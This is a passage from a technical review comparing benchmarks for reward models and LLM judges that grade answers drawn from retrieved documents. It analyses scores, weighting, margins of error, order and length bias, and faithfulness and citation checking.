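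Jin and colleagues published scores for 45 reward models in December 2024. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a generative judge trained to compare answers, came first with 78.3%, followed by INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a discriminative model, with 76.6%. General-purpose commercial models used as judges scored lower, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 70.0%, GPT-4o at 69.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.7%. Some of the 45 models had scored over 90% on general tests.

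Implicit reward models did worst, with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct last at 54.4%, barely above guessing. Jin and colleagues also tried nine models that other researchers had trained to write answers from retrieved documents, and used their probabilities in the same way. These scored between 50.9% and 54.8%, and the training had changed their scores by −1.0 to +2.8 points. Learning to write from documents evidently did little to make a model's probabilities a better guide to which of two answers is better.

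Xu and colleagues tested 11 specialised judges and nine general-purpose models in March 2025. The three highest consistent accuracies came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3%, o3-mini 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 51.9%. The best specialised judge, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%; two of the same researchers helped to build it. Reasoning training seems to help, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 4.4 points higher than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it was trained from.

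Nine of the judges appear in both studies, and their order changes a good deal.

| Judge | RAG-RewardBench, accuracy (guessing 50%) | ContextualJudgeBench, consistent accuracy (guessing 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 78.3 | 39.6 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator-70B | 72.3 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 71.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 66.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.0 | 43.4 |
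| Prometheus-2-7B | 63.8 | 27.3 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 59.6 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5 | 38.8 |

The top model on RAG-RewardBench ranks fifth of these nine on ContextualJudgeBench, and tenth of all 20 models there. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The measures could explain some of this disagreement, because a judge that is heavily influenced by the order of the answers loses more on consistent accuracy. But the two benchmarks also define a better answer differently, and a judge trained on general preferences may be closer to the average opinion of four language models than to a strict rule that puts the documents first. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose a judge from one table could easily get one that is mediocre by the other's standard.

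### How weighting and chance affect a ranking

Jin and colleagues describe their total as an average across subsets, but the published figures match only if every pair counts equally. This gives the citation subset (361 pairs) more than twice the weight of the harmlessness subset (155 pairs). If the six subsets counted equally, the top model would score 80.0% instead of 78.3%.

The weighting hardly matters for the leader, but it does further down the ranking. Self-taught-Evaluator-70B is fourth in the published ranking, largely because it has the best score on citations, the biggest subset. If the subsets were weighted equally, it would drop to ninth. Neither weighting is wrong, and a developer whose system never handles private or harmful material could reasonably leave out the harmlessness subset, where scores range from 12.9% to 94.2%.

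Chance also limits what the scores can show. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p on n pairs is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The conflict subset has 184 pairs, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about six points either way. On all 1,485 pairs, the margin for the top model is about two points. Because the models are scored on the same pairs, the margin on the gap between two of them depends on how often exactly one is right. If that happens on a fifth of the pairs, the margin is about 2.3 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point gap between first and second place.

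ContextualJudgeBench has about 250 pairs in each split, so a split score near 50% also has a margin of about six points. By the calculation above, o1's 2.7-point lead over o3-mini on the whole set is probably real. The next four models are within 1.2 points of each other, so their order means very little. These margins account only for which pairs were chosen, and wrong labels add further uncertainty.

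### Conciseness makes up a quarter of one total

Two of the eight splits in ContextualJudgeBench test conciseness, and most models did badly on them. On the split for questions, 15 of the 20 models had a consistent accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. For o1, which scored 15.3%, this reflects a preference for the longer answer. Even in the order where it did better overall, it chose the concise answer only 34.1% of the time. In principle, order effects alone could also produce a score below 25%, since a judge that always picked the first answer would score zero.

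Leaving out both conciseness splits raises o1's average from 55.3% to 66.7%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and SFRJudge-70B both average 51.4% on the full benchmark, but without those splits the DeepSeek model rises to 60.4% and SFRJudge-70B only to 55.0%, because SFRJudge-70B did comparatively well on conciseness. Anyone who mainly wants to catch unsupported claims and wrong refusals would prefer the DeepSeek model, but the published average does not show this difference.

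The judges did poorly on conciseness partly because of their instructions. In the main experiment, the prompt described the whole order of criteria, and the judge had to work out which one applied. When Xu and colleagues told each judge only the criterion for the split being tested, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 15.7% to 90.6% on the conciseness split for questions, and o1 rose from 15.3% to 64.3%. Judges can evidently prefer the shorter answer when they know the criterion is conciseness. Under the full order, they may have treated the added quotations as extra completeness, which ranks above conciseness.

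The simpler prompt raised o1's total from 55.3% to 63.1%, but nearly all the gain came from the two conciseness splits. Its score for completeness in questions rose only from 48.4% to 50.0%. Telling a judge to look for missing information doesn't help much if it can't work out what is missing from a long text. A judge can check brevity far more easily, and can do it without reading the documents.

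### How often the order changes the verdict

If a judge picks the right answer in its better order but not in the other, its verdict depends on the order. Subtracting a judge's consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, from its accuracy in the better order therefore gives the minimum share of order-dependent verdicts. This minimum is 10.9% for o1, 10.7% for SFRJudge-70B and 18.9% for the smaller SFRJudge-8B. The true shares are higher if the judges got some pairs right only in the worse order.

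On average, judges were right more often when the chosen answer came second, so they leaned towards the second answer, but SFRJudge-70B did better when the chosen answer came first. A fixed correction would therefore help some judges and harm others. The simplest remedy is to run each comparison in both orders.

The order in which judges see two answers matters more when the answers are long. Xu and colleagues averaged the results of six strong judges and grouped the pairs by length. When the answers averaged no more than 32 tokens, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders for 78% to 86% of the pairs, depending on the length of the supplied text. When the answers averaged more than 256 tokens, the range was 50% to 65%. Length may not be the only reason, because many of the longest answers probably come from the conciseness split for questions, where judges do poorly anyway.

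### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A judge can choose the right answer because of its tone and still score a point. To estimate how often judges choose the right answer for the wrong reason, Xu and colleagues examined six judges that explain their verdicts. For each correct verdict, they gave GPT-4o the explanation, the outcome and the criterion for that split, and asked whether the judge had mainly relied on that criterion.

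The six judges had an average consistent accuracy of about 40%, but scores fell by about 20 percentage points when only verdicts with the right reason counted. Roughly half of their correct verdicts were therefore made for some other reason. The judges' explanations were usually sound for refusals and faithfulness, but often not for completeness and conciseness. This is a concern outside the test, because a judge that picks the more complete answer for its style may pick the wrong one when the styles are reversed.

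The 20 points should be treated as approximate for three reasons. The checker, GPT-4o, had a consistent accuracy of only 45.8% on the same test, although reading an explanation is easier than comparing two answers with a document. Xu and colleagues do not report checking its decisions against human ones. The edited answers in the completeness split are also padded, so a judge that rejects one for its padding gives a true reason but still fails the check.

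A written explanation may also differ from what produced the verdict. Discriminative reward models give no explanation, so researchers have to infer what these models respond to by changing the answers or removing the documents.

### Juries, repeated sampling and better prompts

Combining several verdicts often improves weak judgements, so Xu and colleagues tested two ways of doing it on three judges with 8 billion parameters and three with 70 billion. A jury takes the majority verdict of three different judges. Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, runs one judge ten times with some randomness and takes its most common verdict. The juries rarely beat their best member, and repeated sampling made little difference.

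If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes things worse. Sampling the same judge repeatedly removes random slips, but a judge that prefers longer answers will still prefer them in most of ten attempts.

Xu and colleagues attribute the juries' failure to weak agreement between the judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best split. Weak agreement is only part of the explanation, because juries are useful when their judges make independent mistakes. Three judges that were each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would have an alpha of about 0.64. An alpha near 0.2 suggests that the individual verdicts contained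 too little information for a vote to recover. The counting rule also worked against both methods, since a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie and a vote without a clear winner counted as wrong.

Changes to the prompt gave mixed results. Requiring judges to decide whether each answer was faithful before comparing them had almost no effect. EvalPlanner, which asks the judge to write a list of criteria for each question first, raised GPT-4o's consistent accuracy from 45.8% to 51.4% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 38.8% to 37.4%, perhaps because a weaker model writes worse criteria. G-Eval, which combines a written rubric with repeated sampling, raised GPT-4o's to 50.7%. Repeated sampling alone did little for the other judges, so most of this gain probably came from the rubric.

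### Scores from 2026

No one appears to have published scores for the leading commercial models of 2026 on either test set. The best totals, 55.3% and 78.3%, therefore come from models that are now about two years old, and today's judges may score higher.

Scores on general tests have continued to rise. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-8B at 97.6% on RewardBench and 87.6% on the harder RewardBench 2. Its comparison covers five tests, but neither of the two for retrieved documents. In 2024, models that scored over 90% on general tests did much worse on RAG-RewardBench, so the newer scores are a poor guide to how well a model checks an answer against its sources.

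The newest results on ContextualJudgeBench come from Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They held back 400 of the 2,000 pairs for testing and dropped 27 that were too long, leaving 373. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three specialised reward models or judges, and reported plain accuracy. Without further training, the scores ranged from 46.3% to 62.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

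Most of these were ordinary language models used as implicit reward models, and the scoring method strongly favored short answers. Franzone and colleagues summed the log probabilities that the model assigned to each token in an answer. Every log probability is negative or zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. If the average is −1 per token, an answer of 116 tokens scores −116 and one of 281 tokens scores −281, regardless of their content.

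The results follow this pattern closely. For questions, the untrained models scored between 79% and 92% on conciseness but only 24% to 40% on completeness. The large judges that Xu and colleagues tested favoured long answers instead, so a middling total can come from a preference for either short or long answers. Model size hardly mattered under this scoring method. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 55.4%, slightly more than the 54.3% of Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer and about 18 times larger.

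After further training, the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B rose from 56.8% to 72.7%. This is higher than o1's plain accuracy of 60.8% to 66.2%, but the comparison favors Ministral-8B because its training data included the other 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. It could therefore learn the order of criteria and any patterns typical of the models that wrote the rejected answers. With 373 test pairs, its score also has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

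The same experiment casts doubt on the 60.0% that Xu and colleagues print for Skywork-Reward-8B. All eight of the model's split scores are identical to those of DeepSeek-R1, which is almost certainly a copying error. The scores seem more likely to be DeepSeek-R1's, since each is somewhat above that model's consistent accuracy on the same split. Franzone and colleagues measured 46.3% for a Skywork reward model of the same size, which is worse than guessing, and only 2% on the questions that could not be answered from the documents.

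## Do reward models notice claims that the documents do not support?

Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict detect most unsupported claims in short answers to questions, but far fewer in summaries. A much smaller model that only compares claims with documents performs about as well, although it can't assess whether an answer is useful. The published scores for this skill cover models from 2024 and early 2025.

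### The steps behind a faithfulness verdict

Xu and colleagues give an example in which the user asks who has the number one pick in this year's NBA draft. The documents describe the 2015 draft, in which the Minnesota Timberwolves won the first pick, and both the chosen and rejected answers report this. The rejected answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the second pick in 2015, which gave them the number one pick in 2018. The documents do not support the claim about 2018.

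To reject this answer for the right reason, a reward model has to separate it into claims, find the passage relevant to each claim, and determine whether the passage supports it. It then has to weigh the unsupported claim against the answer's appealing features, such as a confident tone or extra detail. Missing support is harder to establish than support, because the model has to check all the documents, whereas a single sentence can show that a claim is supported.

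The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of facts and documents. *MiniCheck* (Tang et al., 2024) gives the example of short biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons for one answer.

Training does not require a discriminative reward model to carry out these steps, because the loss depends only on how it ranks the two answers. If the unsupported answers in its training pairs also tend to be badly written, it can rank the pairs correctly by the quality of the prose. A judge that explains its verdict can work through the claims in its explanation, but it can also form an overall impression first and then justify it.

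Fluent writing can mislead judges even when they are assessing a definite fact. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges often accept a wrong answer when fluent reasoning accompanies it, and that strong judges sometimes do too. Those tests used factual questions and mathematics without supplied documents. The weakness would matter at least as much with documents, because checking an answer against them takes more effort.

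Who wrote the answer can also affect the score. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade 5,364 answers on six qualities, including faithfulness, and compared the grades with human ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher grades than the human ratings justified. The estimate pools all six qualities, so the bias on faithfulness alone may be larger or smaller. Most average grades were between 0.90 and 1.0, which leaves little room to mark down an answer with one bad claim.

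Even an evaluator that checks every claim perfectly must decide how to combine the results. If the score is the share of supported claims, an answer with one unsupported claim out of four gets 75%. Adding six trivial claims from the documents raises the score to 90% without removing the error. A stricter rule fails any answer with an unsupported claim, but then false alarms make long answers more likely to fail wrongly. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 79% of 30-claim answers that are fully supported.

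### How judges score on faithfulness

Xu and colleagues also ran MiniCheck-7B, a support checker with about 7 billion parameters, on the two faithfulness splits of ContextualJudgeBench. They counted the answer to which it gave the higher probability of support as its choice.

The published figures are again on two different scales. The judges' figures are consistent accuracies, while MiniCheck-7B's figure is also its plain accuracy because it scores each answer alone. The table therefore also gives the range in which each judge's plain accuracy must lie.

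| Model | Questions, published | Questions, plain accuracy | Summaries, published | Summaries, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4 | 84.4 to 92.2 | 59.2 | 59.2 to 79.6 |
| o3-mini | 76.4 | 76.4 to 88.2 | 58.0 | 58.0 to 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0 | 72.0 to 86.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 to 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 68.0 to 84.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 to 75.4 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8 | 60.8 to 80.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 to 77.4 |
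| Skywork-Critic-70B | 48.0 | 48.0 to 74.0 | 47.6 | 47.6 to 73.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2 | 83.2 | 70.4 | 70.4 |

On questions, o1 is between one and nine points ahead of MiniCheck-7B on either measure. SFRJudge-70B, the best specialised judge, is behind MiniCheck-7B even at the top of its range. On summaries, MiniCheck-7B's published 11-point lead over o1 is probably too large. Across the whole benchmark, o1 was right in exactly one order on 13% of the pairs. If the same holds for the summary pairs, its plain accuracy there was about 66%, only four or five points below MiniCheck-7B. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the two are roughly level on summaries.

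Training a model to judge general preferences doesn't necessarily help it check whether documents support a claim. Skywork-Critic-70B is built on Llama-3.1-70B, but it scored ten points lower on questions than the ordinary instruction-following version of that model, which scored 58.0%. Reasoning training raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on questions from 68.0% to 74.0%, but its score on summaries stayed at 48.4%.

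Every model in the table except Skywork-Critic-70B has a clearly lower published score for summaries than for questions. One likely reason is length, since the source texts average 1,754 tokens for summaries and 414 for questions. Another possible reason is that many question pairs contain a deliberately unfaithful answer, whereas a summary pair may require the judge to compare two degrees of unfaithfulness. The published results don't show how much each difference contributes to the lower scores.

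### How MiniCheck works

MiniCheck takes a document and a sentence and returns a score for how well the document supports the sentence. A score above 0.5 normally counts as supported. When there are several documents, it compares the sentence with each and keeps the highest score:

support(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c)

Here c is the sentence, D_j is the jth document and M is the checker. A sentence therefore needs support from only one document. The method assumes that this document contains all the evidence for the sentence. That is often untrue for questions that combine several sources, but a developer can join the documents before checking. The method also assumes that each sentence makes sense alone, so one that begins with "She" or "This" may need rewriting first.

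*MiniCheck* includes a summary of a discussion about flight delays, which says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree." In the source, the expert accepts the point about weather and rejects only the one about labour. Three of the sentence's four facts are right, and a reader can find the error only by combining two remarks from different parts of the conversation.

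Tang and colleagues built training data in which one missing sentence can determine whether a document supports a claim. They started from a human-written claim and used GPT-3.5 to split it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document that included all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. GPT-4 then checked that the missing fact could not be inferred from what remained.

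Because those documents were artificial, Tang and colleagues also started from real documents, which they divided into three parts. They had GPT-4 summarise each part in a sentence. They then removed one sentence at a time from the source and had a model label which facts in the summary still had support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. For the main models, they added 21,000 difficult examples from ANLI, an older dataset about whether one text follows from another.

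In this design, the same claim appears with one document that supports it and another that doesn't, so a checker that looked only at the claim would score both the same and get one wrong. Ordinary preference pairs don't force a model to check the documents, since both answers come with the same ones and the better answer may also be better written. This difference in training data probably explains much of why a small checker can compete with far larger judges on this task. The checker also applies only one criterion and never compares two answers in one prompt.

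Tang and colleagues tested the method on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote while answering questions or summarising, with no errors planted in them. MiniCheck-FT5, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. It did not split sentences into separate facts first, so a model can skip that step if it is trained to check every fact in a sentence.

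The low cost matters most for best-of-N. Checking 64 candidate answers with 30 facts each against five documents would take 9,600 comparisons for a single question. Most benchmarks grade far fewer answers, so they can use larger models. Xu and colleagues cite FACTS Grounding, a 2025 leaderboard for answers based on long texts, as an example of a benchmark that uses prompted general models as graders.

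### What a support checker cannot rank

MiniCheck does not take the question as input, so it cannot check whether an answer addresses it. In the example about the library in Ostrey, the user asked when the library opened, and the travel blog says that it "stands beside the market." An answer that only repeats this would get full marks for support. MiniCheck would also pass an answer that cites the wrong document, because it accepts support from any document in the set.

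When the documents could not answer the question, MiniCheck-7B scored the correct refusal above an invented answer in only 20.4% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because a refusal is a claim about what the documents leave out, and no passage states that.

Adding a separate score for each quality doesn't automatically fix this. RAGAS, a set of automatic measures that combines prompted language models with comparisons of text vectors, scored 78.8% on faithfulness for questions and 54.4% for summaries, but only 22.4% and 23.1% on completeness. The low completeness results may be partly due to how Xu and colleagues combined its scores. RAGAS got a completeness pair right only if it also rated the two answers as equally faithful, and two separate numerical scores may seldom tie. A developer who combines a checker with a general judge would need to decide how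 large a difference in support is worth acting on.

### Longer documents and longer answers

Accuracy generally fell as documents got longer, although SFRJudge-70B improved slightly. Longer answers appear to reduce accuracy more than longer documents do. For answers of up to 32 tokens, the six strong judges that Xu and colleagues examined averaged between 43% and 64% consistent accuracy, depending on document length. For answers of more than 256 tokens, the averages ranged from 12% to 58%, and four of the five document-length groups were at 37% or below.

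These figures cover the whole benchmark, so they are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem. Answers in the two faithfulness splits average only about 100 tokens, and many of the longest answers probably come from the conciseness split for questions. Xu and colleagues found that judges did badly when the rejected answer was at least 128 tokens longer and very well when the chosen answer was longer. A preference for long answers could therefore produce much of the apparent effect of length.

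The effect of document length is also hard to isolate, because typical length differs between the splits. The o1 model scored 96.0% on the answerable questions, whose documents average 1,444 tokens, and 48.4% on the unanswerable ones, whose documents average 418. A fairer test would keep the question and both answers the same and add irrelevant documents until the judge began to miss the unsupported claim. That would also be closer to real use, since search systems often return irrelevant pages.

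### Longer tests from 2026

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on much longer texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,944 human-labelled judging tasks drawn from research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, more than 80 times as long as the average answer in ContextualJudgeBench.

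Chen and colleagues tested eight judge configurations, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, each with four kinds of prompt. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, was about 67% accurate. Average accuracy over all 32 combinations was 56%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. GPT-5.2 scored about 46% without reference material or written criteria.

A score below 50% on this test doesn't always mean that a judge did worse than guessing. If a judge gives two reports the same grade, Chen and colleagues count that as wrong unless the human grades also tied. They also count a comparison as wrong if a text is too long for the judge or the judge refuses to grade it. On one set of research reports, the average accuracy was 44%, yet every judge's grades correlated positively with the human grades.

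LongJudgeBench provides little evidence on whether judges notice unsupported claims, because it gives them a model answer, an expert's report or evidence selected for the task as reference material, rather than the pages that a system retrieved. The human graders also mostly assessed other qualities, such as coverage, insight, structure and readability. For one set of reports, their instructions put document quality ahead of exhaustive fact-checking. LongJudgeBench's closest measure of factual grounding is the content quality grade for surveys, which includes factual accuracy.

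Some of the results are still relevant. A reference answer raised judges' average accuracy from 55% to 82% when they had to decide whether the final answer in a long chain of reasoning was correct. Reference material helped much less with one of the sets of full research reports. Judges seem able to use a source well when they know exactly what to compare with it, but with a long retrieved document they have to work that out themselves.

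In two cases, Qwen3-Max gave high scores to reports that looked thorough but mostly did not address the user's problem. One user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a recent method for sending data between programs, and the report of about 14,000 tokens was mainly about a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. In a chemistry case, a 12,000-token report had only a few sentences on the actual problem, yet Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, compared with 5.87 from people. A support checker would not have caught either problem, because a report can have a source for every statement and still fail to answer the question.

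Chen and colleagues also found that longer texts are not always harder to judge. They sorted the texts in each dataset into four groups by length and tested four strong judges on each group. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, the scientific surveys and the chains of reasoning. It did not fall for creative writing, and it showed no clear pattern for the medical reviews. The order of the texts also affected newer judges. GPT-5.2's preference depended on the order in 46% of the creative writing pairs and 56% of the medical pairs, compared with 11% and 23% for Kimi-K2.6.

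*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing support. LRBench has more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic review, labelled for violations of six principles, including groundedness and factual consistency. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier tests for ignoring the context behind an answer, which suggests that judges in LRBench see that context. They report that leading judges struggle to find subtle reasoning errors in long material. Their own judge, Judge-R1, searches several times before it decides and outperformed judges that answer in one turn. This makes sense if much of the difficulty is finding the relevant passage.

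### True statements that the documents do not contain

In the Ostrey example, answer B gives the correct day of opening, although the documents give only the month. ContextualJudgeBench penalizes the extra day, and the RAGferee rules do much the same. In RAG-RewardBench, the outcome depends on how four language models weigh accuracy, usefulness and faithfulness, and they could reasonably reward the added detail.

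MiniCheck has only two labels. The older ANLI data distinguishes claims that the text contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts, but Tang and colleagues labeled both as unsupported, explaining that contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact. The checker therefore treats a correct opening day that the documents omit the same as a date that they contradict.

The main reason to penalise true additions is that a reward model often can't tell them from false ones. The right penalty depends on how often the additions are true and how much harm the false ones do. If a true addition is worth b to the user and a false one costs h, allowing additions pays off only when the share that are true exceeds

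h / (b + h)

If a false statement does ten times as much harm as a true one does good, more than 91% of the additions would have to be true to do more good than harm overall. That ratio might be sensible for drug doses. For a tourist asking about a library, the harm and the benefit may be about equal, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

However, a strict rule can penalise useful explanations, which often include background that no retrieved page states, such as the meaning of a technical term. The line between adding a fact and drawing an inference is also unclear. If one document gives a building's opening year and another gives its closing year, most people would accept a sentence about how long it was open, but a checker that reads one document at a time might reject it. A reward model that penalises all such sentences will favour answers that copy the documents closely, even when a short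 explanation would help the reader more.

Some true statements are unsupported only because the search system missed the right page. Penalising them may still be correct from the point of view of the user, who can't check them. But the training signal then partly reflects search quality, since the same answer would have scored higher if the search had returned that page.

Keeping all three labels would avoid some of these problems. A developer could penalize claims that the documents contradict more heavily than claims they don't mention, and adjust the lighter penalty to suit the subject. The developer could also let the answering model add background, as long as the model marks it as coming from outside the documents. Readers would then know which statements to verify elsewhere, but the reward model would have to check the marking too, because the answering model could label a guess as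 common knowledge.

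## Do reward models notice citations that do not support the sentence?

The reward models of 2024 often missed bad citations. They averaged 62% accuracy on the citation pairs in RAG-RewardBench, compared with 72% on its helpfulness pairs and 50% for guessing. Newer language models that check one citation at a time catch most planted errors, but they also reject many good citations. Citations need a separate check because a sentence can cite the wrong document even when others fully support it.

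### Five kinds of citation error

Suppose the council archive in the Ostrey example (Document 1) adds in a later paragraph, "A reading room followed in 1936." The travel blog (Document 2) still gives 1952 as the opening year and places the library beside the market. An answer can then cite these documents badly in at least five ways.

| Error | Sentence | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | The library opened in May 1932. | None |
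| Unnecessary citation | The library stands beside the market. | Documents 1 and 2, though only Document 2 mentions the market |
| Wrong document | The library opened in May 1932. | Document 2, which gives 1952 |
| Right document, wrong passage | The library opened in May 1932. | Document 1, with the quotation "A reading room followed in 1936" |
| Quotation that supports only part of the sentence | The library opened in May 1932 and gained a reading room in 1936. | Document 1, with the quotation "The town library opened in May 1932" |

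A wrong citation does more harm than a missing one. Readers can see when a citation is missing and know they have to look for the source themselves, but many take a wrong citation as proof and never open it. Partial support is probably the hardest error to spot, because a reader who finds half the sentence confirmed may stop checking.

The usual measures come from ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2023. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages, read together. A sentence with no citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and are not superfluous. In ALCE, a citation is superfluous if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations are enough to support it.

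Take an answer of three sentences:

1. The library opened in May 1932 [1].
2. It stands beside the market [1][2].
3. The council paid for the building [2].

Neither document mentions who paid. Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Of the four citations, only the one in the first sentence and the one to Document 2 in the second count. The second sentence does not need its citation to Document 1, and the citation in the third sentence does not support it. Precision is therefore 2/4, or 50%.

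If the answer dropped the citation from its third sentence, recall would stay at 67% and precision would rise to 67%, even though the claim about the council would be no better supported. A system can also raise recall by citing every document for every sentence, but this lowers precision, so researchers report both.

Under the superfluity rule, citations that support a sentence only in combination still count. For example, if a sentence stated that the two documents disagree about the opening year, neither document would support it alone, but both citations would count.

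ALCE's measures miss the last two errors in the table if the checker reads all of Document 1, because that document supports both sentences. To catch them, the checker has to compare each sentence with the quotation.

### Scores on the citation pairs

RAG-RewardBench can test all five errors in principle, because its citation answers quote their sources in footnotes. But the labelling models graded five qualities, only three of which concern citations, so a clearer or more accurate answer could be labelled the better of a pair even if its footnotes are worse.

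The table gives a selection of the 45 reward models that Jin and colleagues tested, with their accuracy on both subsets.

| Reward model | Helpfulness (262 pairs) | Citation (361 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught-Evaluator-70B | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-RM | 78.6 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 64.4 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 80.5 | 62.9 |
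| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 59.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 70.2 | 54.6 |
| Average of all 45 | 72.1 | 62.2 |

Skywork-Critic-70B, the overall leader, scored almost 18 points lower on citations than on helpfulness. Only Self-taught-Evaluator-70B and Prometheus-2-8x7B did better on citations. Jin and colleagues note that Self-taught-Evaluator-70B can write its own evaluation criteria, which seem well suited to retrieved documents. That may explain its lead, but their printed judge prompt has the model answer without giving reasons, so it is unclear whether it wrote criteria in this test. Size mattered less than one might expect, since the 8-billion-parameter Tülu reward model scored six points higher than INF-ORM-70B.

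Jin and colleagues conclude from the 10-point average drop that reward models struggle with subtle citation errors. This is plausible, though some of the drop probably comes from label errors. Their human check suggested that the labels match a careful reader on roughly 94% of helpfulness pairs and 89% of citation pairs. A reward model equally good at both tasks would then score about 72% on helpfulness and 70% on citations, so label errors would account for two or three of the ten points.

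The prompt may account for more, because it did not mention citations. Judges had to pick the answer that better followed the user's instructions and answered the question. A judge could detect a wrong citation and still reasonably give more weight to the rest of the answer.

This subset gives an advantage to reward models that favour long answers. The advantage is largest in the 75 pairs with science questions from RobustQA, where the chosen answers average 652 tokens and the rejected ones 482. In the 90 pairs from ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the averages are nearly equal (461 and 463).

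### A pair about buying a pistol in Michigan

Jin and colleagues print one citation pair, which shows how much the two answers can differ. The question is about the legal age to own a pistol in Michigan. The chosen answer, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, opens with an uncited remark that the age depends on the seller. It then makes three claims, each with a footnote that quotes a document.

| Claim in the chosen answer | Document quoted | Does the quotation support the claim? |
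|---|---|---|
| An 18-year-old can buy a pistol from a private seller, but only with a licence from the local police or sheriff | 1 | Partly. It covers the licence, but its age limit of 18 is for long guns |
| The licence is valid for 30 days | 3 | Yes, with unneeded text about age limits |
| A buyer must be 21 to purchase from a federally licensed dealer | 3 | Yes, with unneeded text about private sellers |

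The first footnote therefore contains the fifth error in the earlier table, a quotation that supports only part of its sentence. The answer gives the correct age, but the supporting quotation from Document 3 is attached to the next sentence, which makes the claim about 30 days. The first claim also omits an exception. Under Document 1, only buyers without a CPL, Michigan's permit to carry a concealed pistol, need the licence. The other two footnotes support their claims but quote more than necessary, which is a granularity fault.

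The rejected answer, from Phi-3-medium, has no footnotes. It cites "Reference [1]" and "Reference [3]" in the text and reasons in numbered steps. It misreads the same sentence in Document 1 as a rule that a buyer must be 18 to get a pistol from a federal dealer or private seller. It then correctly cites Document 3 for the minimum age to buy from a federally licensed dealer, which is 21, contradicting its first step. It also claims that people under 18 may buy long guns, but Document 1 sets the minimum age at 18.

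The chosen answer is clearly better, but a reward model could score it higher without checking any citations, either because the rejected answer contradicts itself or just because the chosen one has footnotes. A correct choice is no evidence that the model detected the faulty first footnote, because that footnote is in the chosen answer.

The printed prompt asks for a "consistent multi-hop reasoning process" and does not mention footnotes, although the answering models had separate instructions to write them. A judge given only the printed prompt might prefer the numbered steps in the rejected answer, because they follow the instruction more closely.

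Pairs like this one can test whether a reward model agrees with an overall judgement of two cited answers. The answers also differ in format, reasoning and factual accuracy, so agreement doesn't show that the model can tell a good citation from a bad one.

A reward model can compare a sentence with the quotation in its footnote even when it can't see the documents. Some of the accuracy that remained when Coman and colleagues removed the documents from RAG-RewardBench may therefore reflect real citation checking. This checking would not detect an invented quotation, though, because that requires the document.

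### Checking one citation at a time

A developer can avoid mixed differences by giving a judge one sentence and one source. In July 2026, Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight language models on this task in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They had in mind deep-research systems, which search the web many times and write a long report with links. Such systems need checking because, in earlier work that Leung and colleagues cite, the factual support for citations fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

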